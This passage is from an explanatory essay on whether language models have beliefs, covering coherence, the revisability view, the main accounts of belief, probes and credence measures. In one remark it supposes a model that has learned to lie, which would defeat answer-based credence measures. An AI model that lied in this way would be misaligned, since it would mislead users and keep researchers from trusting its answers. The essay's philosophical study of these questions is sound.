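# Coherence and the ability to revise opinions as requirements for attributing beliefs to AI systems

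## What is a belief, and how does a language model come to give its answers?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that have learned from trillions of words how text tends to continue. A chatbot asked for the capital of France will answer "Paris". Whether the model also believes that Paris is the capital of France is a question about belief attribution, or when it is right to say that a person, an animal or a machine believes something.

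Philosophers use the word "belief" broadly, for the attitude a person has whenever she takes something to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) makes clear that a belief in this sense requires no reflection and implies no doubt. People believe, for example, that they have heads and that there is a coffee mug on the desk. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, include among their examples that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey, which closely resembles the Paris case. The belief in question would therefore be an ordinary one, and the right answer is at least a start, but we still need to ask what else a belief requires.

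Many philosophers would add two requirements for a state to count as a belief. It must fit reasonably well with its holder's other beliefs (coherence), and its holder must be able to change it in response to evidence against it (revision). Grace Helton, a philosopher at Princeton, defends a precise version of the revision requirement, which she calls the revisability view, in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It* (2020). On this view, a believer who meets strong evidence against her belief must be able to weaken, suspend or drop it with the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has. Helton's simplest example is someone who believes there is coffee made, sees an empty pot in the kitchen, and stops believing it.

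Whether models have beliefs matters for at least two practical reasons. First, a person who says something false is lying only if she does not believe it; otherwise she is mistaken. If models have no beliefs at all, then no chatbot has ever lied to anyone in the ordinary sense, however false or harmful its answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026) point out in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that researchers who test models for deception therefore take a position on whether models have beliefs, even if they don't mean to. Second, beliefs help us predict behavior. We expect a person who believes the shop is open to walk there, and it would be useful to know whether we can predict what a model does in the same way. Smolin and Wilder found that we can for the most capable models, at least in the three kinds of decision problem they studied. They inferred a single number from some of a model's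 answers, treated it as the model's degree of belief, and found that it predicted the model's other answers well.

### Information, supposition and make-believe

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) rejects as too simple the argument that models have beliefs because they reliably answer questions about the world, and so know things about it, and knowing something involves believing it. People can learn things by consulting an object that knows nothing. A dictionary carries a great deal of information, and tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, but the snow does not know about the wildlife. Perhaps a model's answer about Paris is similar, and the user is retrieving information stored somewhere in the network.

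The comparison with snow somewhat understates what models do, because a model that answers "Paris" will usually also name the Seine when asked which river runs through the French capital, while snow can't infer anything from the tracks in it. This still leaves open what sort of internal state produces the answers, and not every state that represents the world is a belief. Hofweber and colleagues illustrate the difference with imagination. If I am not head chef at a French restaurant, there is nothing wrong with my imagining that I am, but there is something wrong with my believing it, even if the belief makes me more confident in the kitchen. Helton similarly distinguishes beliefs from suppositions, pretences and thoughts that someone merely entertains.

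Philosophers also distinguish belief from acceptance, which means deciding to treat a matter as settled for some practical purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives Michael Bratman's example of a person who believes a ladder is stable but does not accept that it is until she has checked, because so much depends on it.

These distinctions matter more for language models than for most people, because models often write fiction and play roles. If a user asks for a story in which Lyon is the capital of France, the model will write that Lyon is the capital, but few people would conclude that it had changed its mind. The same sentence can come from belief or from make-believe, so a single output, true or false, is weak evidence of what the model believes.

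### Credence and coherence

Beliefs vary in strength. A credence is the strength of someone's belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Bets are a standard way to give this number a meaning. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a certain restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed. Someone who would pay at most 75 cents for the ticket has a credence of 0.75 that the restaurant is open.

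Credence is how strongly someone believes something. As Hofweber and colleagues note, believing with credence 0.99 that Paris is in France is different from believing that there is a 99% chance that Paris is in France. Credence may also differ from plain belief, though how the two relate is unsettled. Someone with one ticket in a big fair lottery can have a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose and still, many people feel, not quite believe it, since she treats the question as open. The same person may believe outright that her son is at school, even though her credence in that is lower.

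Coherence is the fit of beliefs with one another, and it can be logical or probabilistic. Someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not is logically incoherent. Probabilistic coherence requires credences, or degrees of belief, to obey the rules of probability, so credences in a proposition and its negation must add up to 1. A person whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.9 should have a credence of 0.1 in no rain. If her credence in no rain is 0.6 instead, the two add up to 1.5 and are incoherent whether or not it rains.

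Beliefs can be coherent, meaning that they fit together, and still be false. Someone could believe that Lyon is the capital of France, that the French president works in the capital, and that the president therefore works in Lyon. These beliefs are consistent with each other but not with the evidence, which is one reason to treat the revision requirement separately. No one's beliefs are perfectly coherent, so the coherence requirement has to allow some lapses if humans are to meet it.

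### Three accounts of what belief is

How important the two requirements are depends on what a belief is, and the debate about language models draws mainly on three accounts of belief.

Interpretationism is the view that a thing has whatever beliefs best explain and predict its behaviour, assuming it is largely rational. Its best-known defenders are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. If Heddy boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and stocks up on provisions, we explain this by saying she believes a hurricane may be coming. For Dennett, having that belief is just behaving in a pattern like this. He accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess program would therefore have beliefs too. On this view, a model believes that Paris is the capital of France if attributing that belief to it, along with others, is useful enough for predicting its outputs.

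Dispositionalism is the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act, infer and perhaps feel in the ways typical of believing it. Eric Schwitzgebel, its most active current defender, thinks conscious experience belongs in the pattern (a believer feels surprise, for example, on finding out she was wrong). Since nobody knows whether models have any experience, Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, introduces the term belief*, with an asterisk, for the behavioural pattern alone. He spells out what the Paris case would take:

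- The model consistently gives Paris as the capital when someone asks directly.
- It frequently brings the fact in when another question turns on it.
- It rarely outputs a denial, or a profession of ignorance, about the fact or its obvious consequences.
- It commonly draws the straightforward inferences that matter to what it is writing.
- All of this stays fairly stable unless someone presents new evidence against it.

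Both requirements are in that list, though in a relaxed form, because "frequently" and "rarely" allow for slips. Schwitzgebel judged that the models he tried in early 2025 did not meet the conditions in general but showed excellent stability on common knowledge, such as the capital of France.

According to the third account, representationalism, to believe something is to have a stored representation of it that plays the right role in one's thinking. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, forgets about it for days, and then, while watching a video about molluscs, recalls the fact and tells their daughter. On this view, Kai had a stored representation of the fact all along, ready for use in reasoning and planning. For models, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal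 state should meet to count as belief-like. The state should track the truth, it should be coherent, one method of reading it should work across different subjects, and the model should use it in producing its outputs.

The accounts differ over an imaginary visitor, Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft and settles in the United States as a tax lawyer and football fan. Nobody knows what is in his head. Interpretationists can already say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, because he consistently behaves as if he does. Dispositionalists will mostly agree, though Schwitzgebel would also ask about Rudolfo's inner life. Representationalists will take the behaviour as good evidence but will want to know what is going on inside him. The accounts disagree in the same way about what evidence is needed to attribute beliefs to language models, but researchers can examine a model's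 internal workings.

### From training text to an answer

A language model is a very large network of simple units in layers, with a number, called a weight, on each connection between units. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how training sets these weights. Developers split a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They feed the network the beginning of a passage, and the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use the opening of *Anna Karenina* as an example. The network is given the line about unhappy families up to "in its own" and gradually learns to favour "way".

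As the model trains on many passages that mention the French capital, its weights change so that "Paris" becomes more likely in the right places. Nobody enters the fact directly. This stage, which developers call pretraining, produces a base model that completes text well but follows instructions poorly. Given a question about the capital of France, it might continue with more quiz questions.

Fine-tuning turns the model into one that answers requests. Developers train it further on sample requests with good responses, then adjust it again so that it favours the kind of response that people rate highly, for instance as helpful or honest. The most advanced models are also trained to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. After release, a model's weights normally stay fixed, so its conversations with users do not change them.

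The context, which is all the text the model has when it answers, does vary. It includes instructions from the developer, the conversation so far, any documents, and the model's own written reasoning. The network turns each token of the context into a list of numbers and passes these lists through its layers, where a mechanism called attention lets each token's list take in information from earlier tokens. The network then produces probabilities for the next token. The software picks a fairly probable one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because this choice usually involves some chance, asking the same question twice can produce different answers, which complicates any test of what a model stably believes.

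A network's activations, the temporary patterns of activity inside it, depend on both its weights and the context, so a model's answers can change while its weights stay the same. Goldstein and Levinstein note that models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Similarly, if a user pastes in a convincing news report that France has moved its capital to Lyon, the model may well answer "Lyon" for the rest of that conversation and "Paris" to the next user. Whether a change within a conversation is a change of belief is much disputed. Some conclude that because the weights are fixed, a released model cannot revise anything and so, if Helton is right, believes nothing.

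Most people now use a system in which software connects the bare model, meaning the trained network alone, to a search engine, to tools such as a calculator, and often to a memory that keeps notes between conversations. Such a system might look up the capital of France before answering, or retrieve a note it stored last month. The software then adds the results to the context as more text.

It is tempting to read a model's credences straight off its token probabilities, but a probability that the word "Paris" comes next is a probability about text. Hofweber and colleagues propose a bridge. Ask the model whether a proposition *p* is the case, add up the probabilities of all the ways it might assent, call the total *as*(*p*), and do the same for dissent, *ds*(*p*). The credence is then the share of assent in the two together:

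$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to assenting to a claim, 0.2 to dissenting and 0.2 to changing the subject, its credence in the claim comes out at 0.75. They admit that the measure would fail for a model that had learned to lie, since it is based only on the model's answers. Millière and Buckner report a broader argument by Keeling and Street that no available method of measuring a model's confidence is reliable.

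This all assumes that something inside the network represents Paris, France and the relation between them, which is disputed. Some of the best evidence for such representations comes from a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. From its activations alone, they could tell whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they edited the activations to change a square, the model's next move changed to suit the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein take this and similar results from larger models as strong evidence that language models represent the world. But Othello is a small, closed system, and later studies suggest that the model relies at least partly on a collection of local rules of thumb. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects more generally to the argument that a model's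 words are about things because the model exploits a mapping between its internal states and the world. The paper argues that the mapping, even if real, would not show that the model has a mind. It concludes that there is no strong evidence of genuine intentionality (the capacity of a mental state to be about something) in current systems.

Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that models have internal states that represent the world. This does not settle whether models have beliefs, because a state could represent Paris as the capital of France and still be more like a supposition than a belief.

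## Why might belief require coherence, and how much of it?

Coming to believe something changes a person's other opinions in a way that merely supposing it does not. Someone can suppose, for the sake of argument, that Lyon is the capital of France without changing anything else she thinks. If she came to believe it, she would also expect to find the French parliament there, and she would have to stop believing that Paris is the capital. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, the best-known interpretationists, went further and argued that a state with no such connections to other beliefs would not be a belief at all.

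### Identifying a belief by its neighbours

Davidson's argument starts from a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak tree. The cat swerves and climbs a nearby maple, but the dog misses this and stands barking up the oak. Malcolm thought we would be right to say that the dog thinks the cat went up that oak tree. Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, asked which belief this is. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and it may be the tree the cat climbed last time. Does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? In a person these would be different beliefs, since she could have one without the other, and we could find out which she had by asking her, but we have no idea how to tell which the dog has.

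It is not clear that the dog thinks of the oak as a tree. Anyone with beliefs about trees also believes many other things, such as that trees grow, need water and burn. No fixed list of these beliefs is required, but without any of them, nothing would make the belief about a tree rather than about a tall thing that cats disappear into. Logical connections matter in the same way. Davidson's example in *Problems of Rationality* (2004) is the belief that it is about to rain. We would hardly say that someone believed this if she wanted to stay dry but had no tendency to pick up an umbrella, or if she was sure that whenever it rains it pours but did not expect it to pour. A belief's place among other beliefs makes it the belief it is, so it cannot lose all these connections and remain the same belief. Davidson concludes, "Radical incoherence in belief is therefore impossible".

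Suppose a speaker contradicts herself everywhere. She says that it is raining and that it isn't, that rain is dry, and that she is taking an umbrella because the sun is out. Soon we no longer know what she means by "rain", so we cannot say what she believes about it. We normally work out a stranger's meanings and beliefs together, which leaves too many unknowns unless we start with an assumption. Davidson called this assumption the principle of charity. *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas) explains that he later split it into two principles, under which an interpreter should take the speaker's beliefs to be largely true (correspondence) and largely rational (coherence). The interpreter can revise her interpretation as evidence comes in, but she needs the assumption to form one at all.

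Davidson concluded from this that only creatures with language have beliefs, so dogs and babies would have none. Many philosophers reject that conclusion. Unlike the dog, a language model can be asked whether the oak is the oldest tree in sight. But Davidson did not think coherent talk was enough. In Turing's test, a questioner tries to tell a computer from a person by their typed answers. Davidson argued in an essay on the test that the answers alone could never show that the computer meant anything by its words. An interpreter would also have to see what in the world around them caused the computer's responses.

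Dennett's version of the argument is about prediction. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he imagines a mouse that can see a cat at a mousehole to its left and cheese at another to its right. We predict that the mouse will go right because we assume it can combine its belief that there is a cat to the left with its belief that, if there is, it had better not go left. Without that assumption, a mouse with both beliefs might just as well walk up to the cat, and attributing the beliefs to it would not let us predict anything. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett therefore recommends starting from the ideal of perfect rationality and revising downward as circumstances require. Prediction becomes more cumbersome as we find more flaws, and eventually we stop talking about beliefs and predict behaviour from what we know of the thing's design, as we do with a typewriter.

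Representationalists can reply to both men that a person might store many representations that contradict one another and believe every one of them, even if no observer could work out which they were. Dennett knew of this reply and rejected it. He thought that when someone contradicts herself, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs she has. Representationalists have a point, because a person may have beliefs that an interpreter can't discover. But they still have to explain what makes a stored state a belief about rain if it never leads the person to take an umbrella and never combines with her other beliefs about the weather. They might answer that rain usually causes it. That answer is harder to give for a language model, whose contact with rain comes almost entirely through text and images that people have made.

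### What incoherent credences cost

A person either has or lacks a plain belief, but credences come in degrees, and the best-known argument that they should be coherent involves betting. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.5 that it will not. She should then be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she will get back $1 and lose 20 cents whether or not it rains.

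The bookmaker can also guarantee a profit if her two credences add up to less than 1. If they were 0.4 and 0.5, the bookmaker could buy the two tickets from her for 90 cents and collect $1. She is safe from such trades only if her credences add up to 1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

The woman could refuse to bet. She might also overpay for tickets because she enjoys gambling, in which case the prices she pays would not reveal her credences. Davidson discussed a similar Dutch book against someone with circular preferences, and remarked that the argument depends on many questionable assumptions. Such an argument is even harder to apply to language models because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a model cannot actually receive its winnings, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

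A second argument replaces money with accuracy. Count a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, and penalise each credence by the square of its distance from the truth. (This is the Brier score, which meteorologists use to grade forecasts.) The woman's credences then do worse than a coherent pair close by, whether or not it rains:

| Credence in rain, credence in no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it doesn't |
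|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth however the world turns out. In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce used results of this kind to argue for coherence. His argument doesn't rely on betting, but it assumes that credences aim at accuracy. Whether that standard applies to a language model is a separate question.

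Both arguments show that incoherent credences are bad to have, but not that nobody can have them. The woman with the two tickets plainly has some opinion about rain, though her incoherence makes it harder to say what that opinion is. Her credence in rain is 0.7 if we ask about rain, and 0.5 if we ask about no rain and subtract the answer from 1. That gap is small enough that we can still say she thinks rain at least as likely as not, and guess that she will take an umbrella. If her credences in rain and in no rain were both 0.95, one would make her nearly certain of rain and the other nearly certain of a dry day, and we could not predict whether she would take an umbrella.

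### Why full coherence is too much to ask

Dennett's ideal is someone who believes everything that follows from her beliefs and never believes both a claim and its denial. Nobody is like this, and Christopher Cherniak argued in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that nobody could be. One way to check whether a set of beliefs is consistent is to write out a truth table, which has a line for every combination of true and false. Each further independent belief doubles the number of lines. Cherniak imagined a computer that could check a line in the time light takes to cross a proton, and calculated that in the whole history of the universe it could get through the table for only about 138 beliefs, far fewer than a person has. Faster methods exist, but all the known ones can take impossibly long in the worst cases.

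Cherniak proposed a weaker requirement, minimal rationality. To have beliefs, someone must make some, but not all, of the sound inferences that would help her get what she wants, and she must sometimes get rid of inconsistencies. This allows for a man who knows for years that his neighbour is a dentist and that dentists can prescribe antibiotics before he connects the two. It excludes a creature that never draws a conclusion from anything. But a machine that drew one sensible inference in a thousand, by luck, would seem to pass, so minimal rationality needs some further account of how much inference is enough.

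Cherniak was concerned with what finite brains can manage. The preface paradox, which David Makinson described in 1965, suggests that even a person with unlimited time might be right to have inconsistent beliefs. A historian writes a book that makes 300 claims, each of which she has checked and believes. She also knows that long books almost always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that some of her claims are sure to be wrong. Her 301 beliefs cannot all be true, but it is hard to say which one she should give up.

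Her credences, on the other hand, may be in perfect order. If she gives each claim a credence of 0.99 and treats them as independent, her credence that all 300 are true should be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

and she should be about 95% confident that the book contains at least one error. One response is that she doesn't strictly believe the individual claims and only thinks each of them very probable. The price of that response is that people turn out to believe very little of what they have carefully checked. It seems better to allow that plain beliefs can be inconsistent in this way, and to put more weight on the coherence of credences. A chatbot that answers thousands of factual questions firmly and also warns that it makes mistakes is in the historian's position, and the warning is no reason to deny that it has beliefs.

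Other contradictions are harder to excuse. Davidson discusses a man who believes that he is bald and, because that belief is painful, is driven to believe that he is not. Davidson accepted that this happens, but not that the man could believe that he is *both bald and not bald*. If someone seemed to say this, we should conclude that we had misunderstood him. So the man has two beliefs that he never puts together. Davidson's explanation was that a mind can contain partly separate groups of beliefs, with a good deal of order inside each group.

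David Lewis found the same thing in himself, with no painful feelings involved. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), he recalled having thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He suggested that his beliefs were in fragments, that different fragments guided him in different situations, and that the three beliefs never all came into play at once. Andy Egan argued in *Seeing and Believing* (2008) that fragmentation can even be an advantage for creatures like us. Our senses sometimes give us false beliefs before we can check them, and a false belief does less damage if it stays in one fragment than if it spreads through everything we think.

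Fragments can explain too much, because any set of contradictory answers becomes consistent if each answer gets its own fragment. This is a risk when we use them to describe a language model that gives one answer in English and a different one in French. Lewis's fragments were more useful because each would have guided him in many situations, and a friend who knew which one was active could have predicted which way he would turn. If a model's fragment covers only one wording of one question, we learn nothing from it except how the model answered that question.

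Delusions are a harder test. A person with Capgras delusion says that an impostor has replaced someone close to her, often her husband. She may say so with complete conviction and still live with the supposed impostor, without looking for her real husband or calling the police. Some philosophers conclude that she does not really believe it. Gregory Currie, for example, has suggested that people with delusions imagine something and mistake their imagining for a belief.

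Lisa Bortolotti argues against this conclusion in *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009). Delusions fit badly with a person's other beliefs, resist evidence and sometimes fail to guide action. She argues that they differ only in degree from superstitions, racial prejudices and flattering opinions of oneself, which have the same faults and which everybody calls beliefs. She adds that delusions often do guide action. For example, some people with Capgras delusion have attacked the supposed impostor. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The evolution of misbelief*, likewise count delusions as a kind of belief that arises when the normal process of forming beliefs breaks down.

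Bortolotti takes such cases to refute the idea that only a rational creature can have beliefs. They do refute a strict version of it, but Davidson's looser version is harder to refute, because the woman with Capgras delusion is coherent about most things. She knows what a husband is and what an impostor is, and she agrees that the man looks exactly like her husband. We can understand her delusion because so many of her related beliefs are coherent. Davidson said that there is no list of basic principles that every believer must follow, and that how much irrationality we can make sense of is a matter of degree.

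### Two standards for language models

Herrmann and Levinstein, and separately Schwitzgebel, have proposed conditions for attributing beliefs to language models that allow for lapses as large as those of humans. Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the network. They mostly discuss probes, which are small separate programs used to classify whether a model treats a sentence as true, based only on some of the model's activations while it processes that sentence. Their four criteria are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. An internal state can meet each criterion by degrees, and the better it meets them, the more sense it makes to call it belief-like.

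**Accuracy** means that the probe's readings should mostly be right about things we would expect the model to know. Otherwise the state could hardly help explain why the model performs so well. This is Davidson's charity again, and it covers only easy questions, because those are where an interpreter starts. Accuracy is not sufficient, because a probe can get the right answers for the wrong reason. Azaria and Mitchell built an early probe that was more than 80% accurate on common facts, but their test sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would give. The probe had apparently found something that happened to correlate with truth in the original sentences.

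**Coherence** means that the method's readings of a model's beliefs should come close to obeying logic or the rules of probability. They should stay the same when only the wording changes, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same result. The method should also work on combinations of statements. If it can read the model's view of "Paris is in France" and of "Proust was a French author", it should be able to read the model's view of the two joined by "and". One advantage of this criterion is that researchers can test it without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model's credences in the two should add up to 1.

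Coherence is not sufficient for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a probe might find a state that tracks what most Westerners believe, or what is true in some imaginary world, and that this state could also pass tests for coherence. A well-constructed novel is coherent too. Such tests can therefore help rule out a state as a belief, but they can't be used to distinguish belief from make-believe.

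**Uniformity** means that one method of reading a model's internal states should work for every topic, including cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this as a pragmatic requirement, since a state that we had to read differently for every topic would be of little use even if it tracked the truth. They report some weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the pattern of activations marking a statement as true could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

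**Use** requires the model to draw on the state when it produces text, which researchers can test by altering the state. In their example, someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and it recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state. This criterion does the most to distinguish a belief from information that is merely stored in the network, like words in a dictionary.

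A poor result on any of these tests might reflect a flaw in the probe rather than in the model. The early probe's failure on negated sentences showed that the researchers had not found the model's beliefs, but left open whether the model had any.

Schwitzgebel's five conditions for belief* avoid this difficulty because they concern only what the model is disposed to output. He tried them out in March 2025. When he asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs, it sometimes chose waffles, sometimes chose eggs, and sometimes declined to choose until he pressed it. He also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. In one reply, it answered iron and gave iron the atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Cobalt is correct, but he did not think it right to say that the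 model believed* this.

The models of the time had no such trouble with questions like what the capital of France is. Both models are long out of date, so the examples are more useful for showing how the conditions work than for judging current systems. They show that the conditions apply to one belief at a time, so a model can believe* that Paris is the capital of France and have no belief* about waffles.

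This is in slight tension with Davidson's view that beliefs come only in large sets, so that the difference between having some and having none is dramatic. The two views are compatible as long as the beliefs a model does have are numerous and connected. Common knowledge about France would meet that condition, since it includes the Seine, the president, the Eiffel Tower and much else, but a single fact that the model recited perfectly and never connected with anything would not.

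### In-between cases and the threshold

Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Someone who is lively with friends and silent at work is extraverted in some respects but not others, and once we have described how she behaves, there is no further fact about whether she is really an extravert. Belief can be like this. Suppose a woman has moved the kitchen bin to a new cupboard. She tells guests correctly where it is, but for weeks she keeps opening the old cupboard when she has something to throw away. It would be misleading to say simply that she does or doesn't believe the bin is in the new cupboard. Schwitzgebel would call this an in-between case, and he deliberately leaves his conditions for belief* vague enough to allow for such cases.

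A language model could be an in-between case of belief for two reasons. Its answers might fit the pattern only in part, as with the woman and the bin. Or they might fit perfectly while the model had no conscious experience, in which case Schwitzgebel would count it as at best an in-between case of belief, though a clear case of belief*. More coherence would help only with the first problem.

Where the pattern is patchy, he suggests asking whether the attribution is good enough for the purpose at hand. We might say that a robot that assists nurses believes* the pills are in the second drawer if it goes straight to that drawer, tells people the pills are there, and starts a search when they are missing. A nurse who wants to know where the robot will go does not need to know whether it is also coherent about the history of medicine.

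A "good enough" standard might count everything as a believer. Dennett gave the example of the lectern in the hall where he was speaking. If we say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can correctly predict that it will stay put. But we already knew that, and we chose the belief and the desire to fit. An attribution is informative only if it helps us predict what will happen in situations other than the ones we used to make it.

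A usable threshold is therefore enough coherence, over enough situations, for us to learn something new from attributing the belief. People meet it easily despite their lapses. If we know that the historian believes a certain claim, we know what she will say about it in a lecture, whatever she wrote in her preface. The threshold is not exact, and it will be higher when more depends on the prediction, but it still separates Schwitzgebel's two examples. Saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet believed* cobalt was two places to the right of manganese would have been little help in predicting its next answer to the same question. But if we had known that it believed* Paris was the capital of France, we could have predicted which city's museums it would recommend to someone planning a weekend in the French capital.

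## Why might belief require the ability to change one's mind?

Sheryl learns, on excellent evidence, that her local farmers' market takes place on Fridays. A small brain lesion later leaves her unable to give up this view, but the rest of her thinking is intact. When the market moves to Sundays, she sees the flyers, her friends keep telling her, and one Sunday she wanders into it by accident. She still tells people that the market is on Fridays, and every Friday she goes to the usual spot to shop.

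Helton, who invented Sheryl, denies that Sheryl believes the market is on Fridays. Sheryl's view fits with most of what she thinks, she draws sensible conclusions from it, and anyone who knows about it can predict where she will be on Friday. If coherence and predictive value were enough for belief, she would plainly believe it. But Helton thinks the lesion has left her with some other state, such as a supposition or a pretence, because people must be able to revise their beliefs. Helton argues for this surprising conclusion from uncontroversial cases.

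### From "ought" to "can"

Someone who thinks Missoula is the capital of Montana will normally drop the idea when a friend from Montana tells her that it is Helena. People who thought Britain would vote to stay in the European Union stopped thinking so when they read the news the next day. We also expect this of one another. If a father believes that his daughter has not been shoplifting, and then watches security footage of her doing it, he ought to change his mind. Helton builds her argument on that "ought":

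1. If someone believes something and has strong, undefeated evidence that it is false, she rationally ought to revise the belief.
2. If she rationally ought to revise it, she can revise it, using the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has.
3. So if someone believes something and has strong, undefeated evidence that it is false, she can revise the belief, using the mechanisms and skills she already has.

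Evidence is undefeated if nothing else the person knows cancels it. Learning that someone had doctored the footage, for example, would cancel it. Sheryl has undefeated evidence and cannot revise her view, so if both premises are true, her view is not a belief.

Other duties can outweigh the duty to revise. Perhaps a father owes it to his daughter to believe her, whatever the footage shows. Helton thinks he would still have the rational duty to revise, just as someone who stops to help an injured child on the way to a friend's concert has still promised to be there. Simion also argues, in *Resistance to Evidence*, that we are obliged to update our beliefs on evidence that is available and undefeated.

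### What a believer must be able to do

Other philosophers had already made a stronger claim, that believers are strongly *inclined* to follow the evidence. Helton thinks this asks too much of people, who often avoid evidence against their opinions. She cites an experiment in which Schwind and colleagues (2012) asked people what they thought of healthy people taking medicine to improve their mental, artistic or athletic abilities. The participants saw short descriptions of eight arguments, four on each side, and chose one to read in full. They tended to pick one they already agreed with, and their views hardly changed. But when the researchers encouraged participants to read an argument from the other side, they moderated their views. Helton requires only the ability to revise, which the participants had even though they were little inclined to use it.

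The ability to change one's mind has to rest on what the person's mind can do now. Someone who reads no Mandarin can't revise an opinion by looking at a Mandarin text, even if she could take lessons. Helton extends this beyond humans in *The Revisability View of Belief*, an earlier version of the paper that she discussed with critics online in 2015. For an octopus, an extraterrestrial or a machine, we hold fixed the mechanisms of that kind of creature and ask what it could revise with them.

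To revise a belief, the believer must weaken, suspend or drop it herself, but she need not choose to, just as people recognise a friend's voice or fall asleep without choosing to. The evidence must also change her mind in the right way. Suppose a woman who thinks there are no extraterrestrials reads in a reliable newspaper that the government has captured one. If she changes her mind on the strength of that report, she has revised her belief. But if she falls off her chair in shock and the bang on the head wipes out the belief, she has only lost it.

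An ability can also be present but blocked. A fragile glass wrapped in thick padding is still fragile, even though it won't break when someone hits it. Philosophers say the padding masks the fragility. Tiredness, distraction and strong feeling can likewise mask the ability to revise a belief, so Helton can allow that stubborn people still hold the beliefs they fail to revise. A belief can also pass her test if no evidence against it ever turns up. A person who never meets anyone from Montana can believe all her life that Missoula is the capital, provided she would revise the belief if she did meet someone from there. A belief that no possible evidence could count against, such as the belief that nothing is both round and square, passes trivially.

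Helton proposes revisability as a necessary but not sufficient condition for belief. She allows others to add that a belief must guide action or be available for many different inferences.

### Aiming at truth

Her condition resembles an older idea, that belief aims at truth. Bernard Williams argued in 1970 that this is why nobody can just decide to believe something. If a man could make himself think it was sunny whenever he liked, whether or not it was, he could hardly regard the result as a belief about the weather. David Velleman (2000) used the idea to separate belief from similar states. Supposing that it is raining, imagining it and believing it all involve treating rain as a fact. According to Velleman, a state of this kind is a belief if the person, or some system in her mind, regulates it so as to get the truth right.

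Helton points out that a capacity to revise beliefs in response to evidence can exist without an aim at truth, and vice versa. A creature might revise its beliefs because it aims at consistency, or at views close enough to the truth to act on, with no further interest in truth. A state might also aim at truth but be badly equipped to reach it, and Sheryl's view about the market could be such a state. A stopped clock is still a clock because its purpose is to tell the time. By the same reasoning, Sheryl's view could be a defective belief, whereas Helton's argument needs to show that it is not a belief at all.

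### Does "ought" imply "can" in thinking?

The philosopher William Alston objected to the idea of duties to believe, on the grounds that we have duties only over what we control and don't control our beliefs. Helton replies that we seem to have duties over emotions, which we can't produce at will either. You could easily raise your right hand for a large reward, but you probably couldn't make yourself feel grateful to a person you have loathed for years. Yet we think people ought to feel remorse when they have needlessly hurt a friend. The friend may be more upset by the lack of remorse than by the original injury, and pretended remorse would not help. Helton explains these duties by saying that we blame people for what shows their character. A lack of remorse shows that someone cares too little about her friend, just as a belief in astrology shows that someone cares too little about truth.

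This allows for duties to believe, but it doesn't show that people have only the duties they are able to meet. To show that, Helton compares two people with the same mistaken opinion about what a text means. Both look at a Mandarin translation that would correct it, but only one reads Mandarin, and only she can have a duty to change her mind. Helton adds a second case because the difference might instead be that only the Mandarin reader has the evidence. In this case, a woman in the middle of a long mathematical proof has everything she needs to reach a very difficult conclusion, but she cannot reach it because she is at the limit of what her mind can process. It would be harsh to say that she rationally ought to reach it.

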